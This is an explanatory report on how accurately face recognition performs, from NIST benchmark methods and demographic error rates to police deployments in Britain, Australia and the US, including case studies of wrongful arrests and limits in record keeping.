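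*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) found that 28.75% of the test pictures in one public collection of brain scans, and 65.74% in another, were near-copies of training pictures. The first collection also includes most of the second, so about four in five pictures in a supposedly external test between the two were already in the training data. Removing every contaminated picture left 559 in the second collection and 130 in a third. With 130 pictures, an accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points.

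## Independent tests of commercial face recognition

Public test photographs leak into training data, so the most trustworthy scores for commercial face recognition come from photographs that developers can't obtain. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) holds millions of these. Developers worldwide can submit their software for free, and NIST runs it on its own computers without examining how it works.

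Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) tested 127 algorithms from 45 developers in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*. The main collection held 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. The programme has since grown and split in two. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* page describes one branch for recognising people and another for analysing images, including judging their quality. New entrants to the search test must now first reach a minimum accuracy in 1:1 comparison, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*.

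Similarity scores from different products aren't comparable. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk about NIST's tests, gives the scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Idemia's software scored the pair at 6,803.72 and Paravision's at 0.4118, yet both scores were strong matches. NIST therefore fixes an error rate instead of a score. It searches for people who aren't in the gallery and finds the threshold $T$ at which a chosen share of those searches, such as 2 in 1,000, return a match. It then searches for people who are enrolled and counts the misses:

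$$\text{FNIR}(N,R,T)=\frac{\text{searches with no correct match in the top } R \text{ scoring at least } T}{\text{all searches for enrolled people}}$$

$N$ is the number of people in the gallery. Setting $T=0$ models a police investigation, in which the software always returns a list of candidates and a person reviews them. The false positive rate is then 100%, because every search for someone who isn't enrolled returns innocent people.

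### Results by type of photograph

NIST reports separate results for separate kinds of photograph. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's summary, distinguishes supervised border photographs from those taken at unsupervised kiosks, where travellers may look at the screen instead of the camera. Other tests use webcam pictures or side views of people under arrest. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* lists the leaders in early 2023:

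| Photograph searched | Most accurate developer |
|---|---|
| Mugshot, gallery of 12 million | Idemia |
| Mugshot taken at least 12 years later | NEC |
| Webcam picture | SenseTime |
| Profile view | CloudWalk |
| Border photograph against visa photograph | CloudWalk |
| Kiosk photograph against visa photograph | CloudWalk |

A buyer who looked only at the mugshot result would have picked a different product from one who looked at profile views. By August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) was advertising first place in all the mugshot tests and the visa-border test. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between vendors had narrowed. A month later, Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (2026) described accuracy in the newest search results as having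 several dimensions.

Even algorithms far down the ranking make few errors on good photographs. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs in March 2026 failed to match 1.08% of same-person pairs. Choosing among leading vendors can therefore change accuracy on such photographs by at most about one percentage point.

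The photograph can greatly affect accuracy. In a search test that Grother attributes to a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm, the miss rate was 15.5% for girls and 22.3% for boys who were enrolled in their early teens and photographed again ten years later. Some other algorithms did much better, so the choice of vendor matters most when the photographs are difficult.

### Progress since 2018

Grother and colleagues reported that in 2018 the best algorithms missed fewer than 0.2% of enrolled people in a gallery of 12 million. Idemia's 2023 result of 99.88% corresponds to a miss rate of 0.12%. Part of this improvement came from a change to the test images. NIST (2021) removed pictures that should never have been in the frontal mugshot set, including side views, tattoos of faces and faces printed on T-shirts. This lowered every algorithm's miss rate without any change to the software.

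Kim and colleagues cite a miss rate of 0.13% for searches of border photographs against visa photographs. They give the gallery as 12.4 million people, but Neurotechnology gives 1.6 million for that test, so the search may have been easier than they suggest. IDEMIA Public Security says its visa-border errors fell by more than 40% between its 2025 and 2026 entries, but gives no absolute rates. If the starting rate were 0.13%, a 40% cut would prevent about five misses in every 10,000 searches.

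The gains since the early years of deep learning are much larger. For the pair of Lennon photographs, Grother also gives the share of different-person pairs that would score at least as high:

| Software | Different-person pairs scoring as high | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cogent, 2014 | 48% | Failed match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.2% | Failed match |
| Idemia, 2024 | Less than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
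| Paravision, 2025 | Less than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |

To show how well current software handles pose, Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait of himself among portraits of 12 million other people and searched for it with other photographs of himself. In the 2023 version, the software ranked the right portrait first with a high score for several photographs, including ones with his head turned 50 and 60 degrees. The 2026 version, with ten algorithms, added a full 90-degree profile and a face pitched by 55 degrees. The software still failed on a few photographs. For one, the right portrait did not appear in the top 50, and for another only one algorithm found it, in 15th place.

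These are one man's photographs, chosen for a talk, so they show what the software can do but not how often it succeeds. They still go well beyond the academic pose tests, which compare pairs at lenient thresholds.

### Poor photographs can also cause false matches

The academic experiments on tiny faces gave conflicting results on whether a fixed threshold leads to missed matches or false ones. Grother reports that low-resolution comparisons can produce false matches. In one example, a 32-by-24-pixel face image received a high similarity score against a photograph of a different person. Turning the head also raised the rates of both missed and false matches, so a threshold chosen for one false match in a million frontal comparisons may let through many more false matches when the faces are turned.

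A vendor's advertised false match rate applies only to photographs like those used to measure it. Grother calls the range of acceptable conditions the "capture envelope" and advises operators to keep abnormal images away from the network. The envelope includes limits on pose, resolution, blur, lighting, expression and face coverings. The limits for a portrait can be strict, such as 5 degrees of yaw or pitch and 8 degrees of roll.

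### Why image-quality scores predict less than they did

Operators can enforce such limits with software that measures image quality. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* tests two kinds of this software. One detects specific defects, so that a camera operator can ask someone to face forwards or move into better light. The other gives each photograph a single score, which should be low if the photograph is likely to fail a later comparison.

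In September 2026, Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reported on tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency. Poor quality scores did not always predict matching failures. Better recognisers can cause this without any change in the quality software, as an invented example of 10,000 photographs shows:

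| | Older recogniser | Newer recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among 200 photographs with poor scores | 120 | 6 |
| Failures among the other 9,800 | 80 | 4 |
| Share of poor-scoring photographs that fail | 60% | 3% |
| Share of all failures that had poor scores | 60% | 60% |

The quality software flags the same share of the failures in both cases. With the newer recogniser, however, an operator who rejects every poorly scored photograph must retake 200 to prevent six failures. Retaking them may be easy at a passport office but difficult in a refugee camp, where people may have travelled a long way to register.

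This argument against rejecting photographs automatically concerns only missed matches. A recogniser that rarely misses a match could still produce false matches on very small faces, so an operator might reasonably relax the limits on pose while keeping a strict minimum resolution.

### Differences between demographic groups

NIST's main study of demographic differences, published in December 2019, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million images of 8 million people, according to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. False match rates varied widely between algorithms and were higher for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the very young and the old.

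Grother gives more detailed figures for a 2023 algorithm from the vendor Innovatrics. The overall false match rate at the chosen threshold was about 1 in 33,000. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35 born in the same country, the rates were:

| Country of birth | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

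The gap widens when women and other ages are included. For pairs of Nigerian women over 65, the rate was 1 in 72.

How much these differences matter depends on the use. At a passport gate, a false match requires a traveller to present someone else's passport, and even the rate for Ghanaian men would stop nearly all randomly chosen impostors. In a search, small rates add up across the gallery. For a person from group $i$, the chance of a false match is approximately

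$$\text{FPIR}_i\approx\sum_j \text{FMR}_{ij}\,g_j$$

where $g_j$ is the number of enrolled people from group $j$ and $\text{FMR}_{ij}$ is the false match rate between the two groups. In Grother's example, a gallery holds 20,000 people from one group, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, with a rate of 1 in 10 million. The two groups never match each other. If the system searches for 1,000 unenrolled people from each group, it produces 200 false matches in the first group and 8 in the second, even though the first group makes up only a fifth of the gallery.

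Some algorithms do not follow this formula because their false positive rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows, but the rate can still differ between groups. Grother shows results for 38 search algorithms, each with its threshold set to give a false match in about 1 in 500 searches for Eastern European women. For East Asian women, the median algorithm falsely matched another East Asian woman in about 1 in 13 searches. Rates across the algorithms ranged from 1 in 2.5 to 1 in 1,600, so a large gap is common but avoidable. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that training data is part of the cause.

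The Security Industry Association argues that important US government programmes use the most accurate algorithms and that accuracy depends on the application. False matches still need a separate check, because an algorithm can find nearly every enrolled person and still mistakenly match strangers more often in some demographic groups than in others. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that these differences were still present in NIST's 1:1 results in September 2026. An operator can raise the threshold until the worst-affected group has an acceptable false match rate, but the system will then miss more people in every group.

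### Tests with cameras and volunteers

NIST tests software on stored photographs, while the Department of Homeland Security tests cameras and software together by having volunteers walk through a mock checkpoint. In its 2020 trial with 582 volunteers, the median combination of camera and software identified 93% of people without masks, and the best identified 100%. With masks, the median was 77% and the best was 96%. The median miss rate of 7% for unmasked people is far above the miss rates NIST reports for good photographs, partly because a camera can fail to take a usable picture.

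In 2022, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the live system that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use, which runs NEC software, in trials with about 400 volunteers in London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 0.6, the system identified 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist as they walked past. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, about 1 in 6,000 passers-by who weren't on it triggered a false match. With 1,000 people, the rate was about 1 in 60,000, consistent with the formula above. When the laboratory searched with good still photographs instead of live video, the software found the right person every time.

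The laboratory found no statistically significant differences by sex or ethnicity in the live system at a threshold of 0.6. However, false matches were so rare at that setting that the test could have missed a large relative difference, so the result is limited evidence of equal treatment. At lower thresholds, Black volunteers triggered more false matches than others.

In December 2025, the British government published the laboratory's results from a later test of the Police National Database's retrospective search tool, which used a different algorithm, from the vendor Cognitec. At a low threshold, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. It was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The police forces' live system and the national search tool therefore need separate evidence, even though the same laboratory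 tested both.

### What these tests leave out

NIST's lowest error rates come from photographs of people who stood still for a photographer. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020) warn that most of the mugshots are excellent portraits of cooperative subjects, taken with an attendant present. Even so, some photographs in NIST's collections need human review, because in at least 5% of images the scores were too weak to separate true matches from false ones (NIST, 2019).

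Faces are harder to recognize in video than in still photographs. For a 2017 video test, NIST limited the gallery to 48,000 people because the faces were often small, badly lit or turned away, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report reveals the difficulties of identifying faces in video images*. NIST has a newer test that uses video of people who aren't cooperating, but the leaderboard scores that vendors advertise come from still photographs.

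The tests also depend on knowing who is in each photograph. If a database lists one person under two names, a correct match between the two records counts as a false match. According to Grother, such errors, along with twins and siblings, explain why some pairs of supposedly different people score as high as true matches. Twins are a problem for users as well, since twins and other multiple births made up 3.2% of US births in 2022.

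A good NIST score does not guarantee that a product will perform well, because the version a customer installs may differ from the one the developer submitted, and the customer chooses the camera and threshold. Some common uses have never been tested. ROC (2024), a vendor, pointed out that nobody could name the most accurate product for comparing a selfie with an identity card, because NIST's seven 1:1 collections did not cover that task. ROC also complained that most people treat the leaderboard's default order as the overall ranking, although it is based only on visa-border errors.

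The main recognition tests include no deliberate attacker, so a low error rate in them is not evidence that software resists printed patches or computed pixel changes. NIST separately tests software that detects masks and other disguises, and software that detects morphs, which are blends of two people's faces that might let both use one passport. Grother reports that detectors examining a single picture can catch morphs made by a familiar method but do not generalise to new ones. Comparing the suspect picture with a live photograph works more generally.

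### The case for testing in this way

The evaluators argue that a large, repeatable test on photographs hidden from developers makes products comparable and reveals weaknesses that a customer would struggle to find. They do not present the results as a forecast of performance at a particular airport or police station. Measuring a false match rate of one in a million with the usual minimum of ten errors takes ten million comparisons, which few customers could collect with reliable labels. Tests on that scale revealed the differences between demographic groups.

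Regular testing also shows customers when their software is out of date. Grother considers old algorithms a risk in themselves and recommends contracts that allow regular replacement. An agency still running the 2014 software from the Lennon example would have much higher error rates than those on the current leaderboard, and no change to its cameras would fully eliminate the difference.

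## Records of face recognition in police use

Police use face recognition either to scan crowds or to search for one suspect. In live scanning, a camera system compares everyone who walks past with a watchlist, and officers wait nearby to stop anyone who triggers an alert. In a still-image search, which British police call retrospective, police take a picture of an unknown suspect after a crime has happened and look for that person in a gallery, such as a database of arrest photographs. A false match in live scanning usually leads officers to talk to the wrong person in the street, while one in a still-image search can lead detectives to someone who was nowhere near the crime. Forces publish fairly detailed counts for live scanning but very little about how still-image searches turn out.

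### Scanning crowds in London and Western Australia

Western Australia's police ran a live facial recognition trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with cameras on or near marked police vehicles at 43 locations. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Unreliable Facial Recognition Technology Will Soon Be Used by Police Nationwide* reports a watchlist of 4,000 photographs, some of suspects and others of missing people. The Western Australian Government's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts (nine of them incorrect) and 122 arrests.

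London's Metropolitan Police, in its annual report for the year to September 2025, counted more than 3.1 million faces, 2,077 alerts, ten false alerts and 962 arrests. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at some of London's busiest railway stations and got only one alert, which was false.

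| Force | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | 3.1 million | 2,077 | 10 | 1 in 310,000 | 0.5% |
| Western Australia | 1.38 million | 292 | 9 | 1 in 153,000 | 3.1% |
| British Transport Police | 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

The last two columns measure error differently. Western Australia's police published an error rate of 0.00065%, which is nine false alerts divided by all the faces scanned. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* divides the same nine by the number of alerts and gets 3.1%. Both calculations are correct. The police figure is the chance that a scanned face triggers a false alert, which matters to the public. The 3.1% figure matters to an officer deciding how to approach someone, because it is the chance that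 an alert points to the wrong person.

The railway pilot's false alert rate per face was about the same as the Metropolitan Police's, yet every alert it produced was wrong. There were only one, nine and ten false alerts, so the differences in the per-face column could easily be chance. The forces differ much more in how often they found someone on the list. The Metropolitan Police did so about once in every 1,500 faces and Western Australia once in every 4,900, while the railway pilot never did.

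### How many alerts are right

The share of correct alerts depends on how many listed people walk past as well as on the software. Suppose $N$ faces pass the camera and $W$ of them belong to people on the watchlist. If the system detects a share $d$ of those people and wrongly flags a share $f$ of everyone else, the expected share of alerts that are right is about

$$\frac{dW}{dW+f(N-W)}$$

The National Physical Laboratory's trials give realistic values: 89% for $d$, and for $f$ either 1 in 60,000 or 1 in 6,000, depending on the length of the watchlist. For a crowd of 100,000, the formula gives:

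| Listed people in the crowd | Alerts that are right, at 1 in 60,000 | Alerts that are right, at 1 in 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99% | 91% |
| 20 | 91% | 52% |
| 2 | 52% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The same software's alerts can therefore be right nearly every time in one place and wrong half the time in another. A longer watchlist gives each person who isn't on it more people to be mistaken for, but it may also mean that more people in the crowd are listed. Adding people who are unlikely to pass the camera only increases false alerts.

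At the Perth Royal Show, where few people in the crowd were on the watchlist, the Western Australian trial's cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts. That is one alert per 15,000 faces or so, compared with one per 4,700 for the whole trial. The published results don't include the number of false alerts at the show. At the trial's average rate of false alerts per face scanned, one or two of the 15 would have been false, or about 10%, compared with 3% for the whole trial.

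A short deployment with no false alerts is weak evidence of accuracy. In November 2025, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tried live facial recognition for immigration enforcement at the Welsh port of Holyhead. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* reports about 7,500 faces scanned, two interventions, one arrest or other disposal, and no incorrect alerts. A system that wrongly flagged 1 in 2,500 faces would have about a 5% chance of scanning 7,500 without a false alert. At that rate, the Western Australian trial would have produced about 550 false alerts.

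Early live systems did much worse than current ones. When South Wales Police scanned crowds around the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,297 of the 2,470 alerts were wrong. University of Essex researchers studied early trials by the Metropolitan Police and found that 14 of the 22 matches that led officers to stop someone were inaccurate, as CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026) reports. Incorrect alerts in South Wales have since fallen steeply, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*. Better software probably accounts for much of this, but thresholds, cameras and watchlists have also changed, and the deployment records don't show how much each change contributed.

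### What the live records leave out

A police force can count false alerts because officers speak to the people who are flagged, but it can't count people on the watchlist who walk past without triggering an alert, because nobody knows they were there. The Home Office's deployment record for Holyhead, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), has columns for the watchlist size, threshold, alerts, incorrect alerts, arrests and faces seen, but none for missed people.

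Western Australia's 283 correct alerts are not enough to determine how many listed people the system missed. It could have detected 89% of them and missed about 35, or detected half and missed 283. Similarly, in the railway pilot, nobody on the watchlist may have passed through the stations, or some may have and the cameras missed them. The only way to distinguish between these possibilities is a test with volunteers whose faces are on the watchlist, like the laboratory's.

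Publishing false alerts but not misses also favours high thresholds, because the published totals leave out the additional people a high threshold misses. The cameras at Holyhead used a threshold of 0.64, above the 0.6 at which the laboratory measured a detection rate of 89%, so a similar system would probably detect fewer people there. The higher threshold may be reasonable, since a false alert takes up an innocent person's time and may embarrass them.

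Arrest totals are hard to interpret too. EconoTimes notes that Western Australia's summary leaves out how many of the 122 arrests followed directly from an alert. In the first week, the police reported 33 alerts, one of them false, and 41 outcomes: 18 arrests, 21 registered sex offenders spoken to and two welfare checks. Either some people were counted in more than one category or some arrests didn't result from an alert. Over the whole trial, 146 of the people identified were registered sex offenders, so a correct alert doesn't always mean that the police were looking for someone to arrest.

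The summary has no breakdown by demographic group, and the police are evaluating the trial themselves. The Metropolitan Police did report that eight of its ten false alerts concerned Black people. Ten cases are too few to reliably estimate the difference between groups, but the laboratory tests are a separate reason to expect one at lower thresholds.

Checks after an alert limit the harm from a false match. In Western Australia, officers reviewed each alert, and an alert alone did not justify an arrest. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that officers spoke to all nine wrongly flagged people and arrested none of them. An officer responding to an alert can compare the person's face directly and ask for identification, while a detective with a list of candidates from a blurred image has no such quick check.

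### Why a search can always find someone

In a still-image search, British police compare a picture from a security camera, phone, dashcam, video doorbell or social media account with photographs taken on arrest. According to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, a specially trained operator then looks at the results. If the operator confirms a possible match, an investigating officer reviews it again along with the other evidence.

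Many systems can return candidates however low their scores, as in NIST's tests with the threshold set to zero. If the culprit isn't enrolled, the top candidate is the stranger who looks most similar to the software. Suppose police run 1,000 searches this way, the culprit is in the gallery in 600 of them, and the software ranks the culprit first in 540. The software has then found the culprit in 90% of the searches where it could, but the first-ranked candidate is innocent in 460 of the 1,000 searches.

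The chance that a match is right depends on the score, the size of the gallery and whether the culprit is in it. A larger gallery is likely to contain a closer look-alike, which is one reason a "93% match" doesn't mean a 93% chance that the match is right.

Britain's police gallery still includes custody photographs that the High Court ruled in 2012 forces must delete. Computer Weekly cites a former biometrics commissioner's estimate that there are "probably several million" of them. Keeping these photographs exposes people who should not be in the gallery to false matches.

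A threshold can remove weak candidates, but it also removes correct ones. In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that British police leaders had raised the threshold on the national search tool to reduce its demographic bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and the leaders reversed the change after forces complained.

### What inspectors found in Britain

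The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* explains that the department asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to examine still-image searches after tests found bias in the national tool. The inspectorate reported in November 2026. British police ran 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software.

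That is about 216,000 searches with a possible match. The percentage counts these searches whether or not the culprit was on the list, so it is not an accuracy rate. It also depends on the threshold, as the drop from 56% to 14% showed. Calculating an accuracy rate would require the number of searches in which other evidence later confirmed or ruled out the candidate.

The inspectors found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without making enough other checks. Some forces did not always record their use of face recognition, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why. Without these records, individual mistakes are hard to trace and nobody can calculate how often searches go wrong.

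In a 2025 report, the same inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the available databases before closing any investigation that had a usable image, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. The two reports are compatible if forces add checks as fast as they add searches, but the 2026 findings suggest that some have not.

### Skipped checks in New York

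New York's Department of Investigation published a review on 17 November 2026. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, the review found that the city's police largely comply with a law on disclosing surveillance technology, but it also found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. The police said they were reviewing the report.

The New York police ran about 26,000 face searches in 2025, about a third of them without a supervisor's review, according to reporting by the news site Patch cited in CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026). CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) gives the number of unreviewed searches as 8,700. An unreviewed search did not necessarily produce a wrong match, and many searches may have produced no useful candidate. A review would also not have caught every error. In the experiment by Merino and colleagues,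 people comparing very small faces stayed fairly certain of their answers even when they did no better than chance. A supervisor who sees the same blurred still may agree with the analyst.

A supervisor could more easily catch misuse that can be spotted without judging a face. The investigators found that analysts had searched with photographs of celebrities as stand-ins for a suspect, against the force's policy. The software then computes an embedding of the celebrity's face and returns people who resemble the celebrity. Even a perfect algorithm can't correct this without a picture of the suspect.

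Under the force's policy, a match is "solely an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest". Probable cause is the level of evidence American police need for an arrest. The rule is sensible, but it gives little guidance on how much further evidence officers need or whether that evidence must be independent of the match.

### From a candidate to an arrest

The best-known wrongful arrest began with the theft of several watches from a shop in Detroit in October 2018. The security video was dark and grainy, and the thief wore a cap. Michigan State Police searched a still from it against a database that included driving licence photographs. The search returned Robert Williams's expired licence photograph as a candidate, ranked ninth according to evidence in his lawsuit. Detroit police put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video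 but never seen the thief in person. The contractor picked Williams. In January 2020, officers arrested him outside his home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

The software produced only a ranked list of possible matches from a poor picture, and people decided to pursue Williams, whose name was on it. The line-up then appeared to confirm the match but added little evidence, because the contractor knew the thief's face only from the same video, and the software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in it. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

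New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who is unconnected to the Detroit case, in April 2025 over a public lewdness incident in Manhattan. The *New York Times* reported that the software had returned six candidates from a grainy still, and that the victim then picked Williams from a photo line-up. The victim had seen the offender in person, so this line-up was better evidence than the one in Detroit. It still had the same flaw, because a search for similar faces can easily find an innocent person whom a witness will mistake for the culprit.

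Other facts should have stopped the case. Williams told CBS New York that the suspect was 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he is 6 feet 2. A face recognition network can't detect this difference, because the alignment step scales every face to the same size, but a detective can. Police held him for two days. Williams's lawyer, Diane Akerman of the Legal Aid Society, told The Chief that the prosecution continued even after the defence said it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. The case was eventually dismissed.

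In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The local station Action News Jax reported that a search by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office gave a 93% match with Robert Dillon, who lived some 300 miles away in the Fort Myers area. Witnesses picked Dillon's photograph from a line-up, and officers arrested him in August 2024. Prosecutors later dropped the case. The high score was a worse software error than a ninth place on a list, because it made the match with a stranger look reliable. But the distance was a reason to check where Dillon had been that day before arresting him.

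McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes a pattern of Jacksonville police treating candidate results as probable cause instead of as leads to investigate independently. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* examined records from 23 American police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime.

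Better algorithms would prevent some of these arrests, mostly by ranking the culprit first when the culprit is in the gallery. They would help less when the culprit isn't in the gallery, because the search would then return closer look-alikes. In both cases, evidence that doesn't depend on facial resemblance, such as phone location, bank records, work shifts or a suspect's height, can contradict a false match, which a line-up often can't do.

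### Why the cases do not give an error rate

The Legal Aid Society says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in New York in five years. If the police had run 26,000 searches in each of those years, that would be seven arrests in 130,000 searches, or about one in 18,600. This rate is very weak evidence that such arrests are rare.

One legal organisation knows of seven cases in New York. There may be others, because a person may never learn that a face search led to their arrest, and some defendants accept a plea bargain before anyone examines the evidence. The Innocence Project, which works to overturn wrongful convictions, also counts at least seven confirmed misidentifications, six of them involving Black people. If its list is meant to cover the whole country, either it omits some of the New York cases or the two organisations count different things.

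The seven cases should also be divided by the number of arrests rather than searches, since most searches probably don't lead to an arrest. If one in 50 did, there would have been 2,600 arrests, and the seven cases would be about one in 370. Neither rate includes innocent people whom officers questioned or investigated but didn't arrest.

Current statistics on police use of face recognition mostly count searches, though better record keeping could fill much of the gap. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025) gives 3,813 searches of the national database by Police Scotland in 2023–24, compared with 31,078 by the Metropolitan Police and 1,727 by South Wales Police. Calculating an error rate would also require the outcome of each search: whether an officer pursued a candidate, what other evidence turned up, and whether the candidate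 proved to be the right person.

The wrongful arrests still show that a policy of calling matches "leads" doesn't reliably stop officers from treating them as identifications. They also show how this happens.

### What the police gain

Some of the evidence that live face recognition helps police is hard to dismiss. The Metropolitan Police fixed live cameras to lampposts and buildings in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations, or one every 35 minutes, including people wanted for kidnap, rape and serious sexual assault. One was a woman wanted for failing to appear in court over an assault in 2004, according to Manx Radio's *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial*. Police had failed to find her by ordinary means for more than 20 years,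 so they very probably would not have caught her without the cameras.

For many other arrests, nobody knows whether officers would have found the person anyway, or how soon. The force also points to a fall in crime, but crime in one district can fall for many reasons, so a comparison with similar districts without cameras would be better evidence.

Still-image searches mainly save time. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications typically took minutes with the technology and around fourteen days without it. In one case, South Wales officers used images from security cameras, including one on a bus, to arrest Craig Walters within 48 hours of an attack on a woman. A court jailed him for life in 2021. Like lists of wrongful arrests, examples chosen by the police show that an outcome happens but not how often.

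Costs vary with how often a force uses the equipment. South Wales Police spent more than £3.5 million on face recognition over several years from 2017, and Biometric Update links the technology to 93 arrests in that time, or about £38,000 per arrest. Much of the spending came early, with £1.1 million spent in 2017 and just over £188,000 in 2024. The arrest count also excludes missing people found and any crimes deterred.

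Falling error rates won't settle the argument over live scanning, because even a system that made no mistakes would scan everyone who walked past. In *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, the civil liberties group Statewatch accepts that objections based on inaccuracy will weaken as the software improves, but it stresses wider concerns about privacy and democratic life. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Guariglia (2025) argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that the technology is too dangerous in police hands whether or not it is accurate.

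Police use of face recognition is growing quickly. Police in England and Wales deployed live facial recognition 613 times between 2015 and late September 2025, 463 of them in 2024 and 2025, according to a consultancy's count cited in *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025). In November 2026 the British government announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog for the technology (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). If the watchdog can require forces to record what happens after every still-image match, it could calculate an error rate, which can't be worked out from arrests or success stories.
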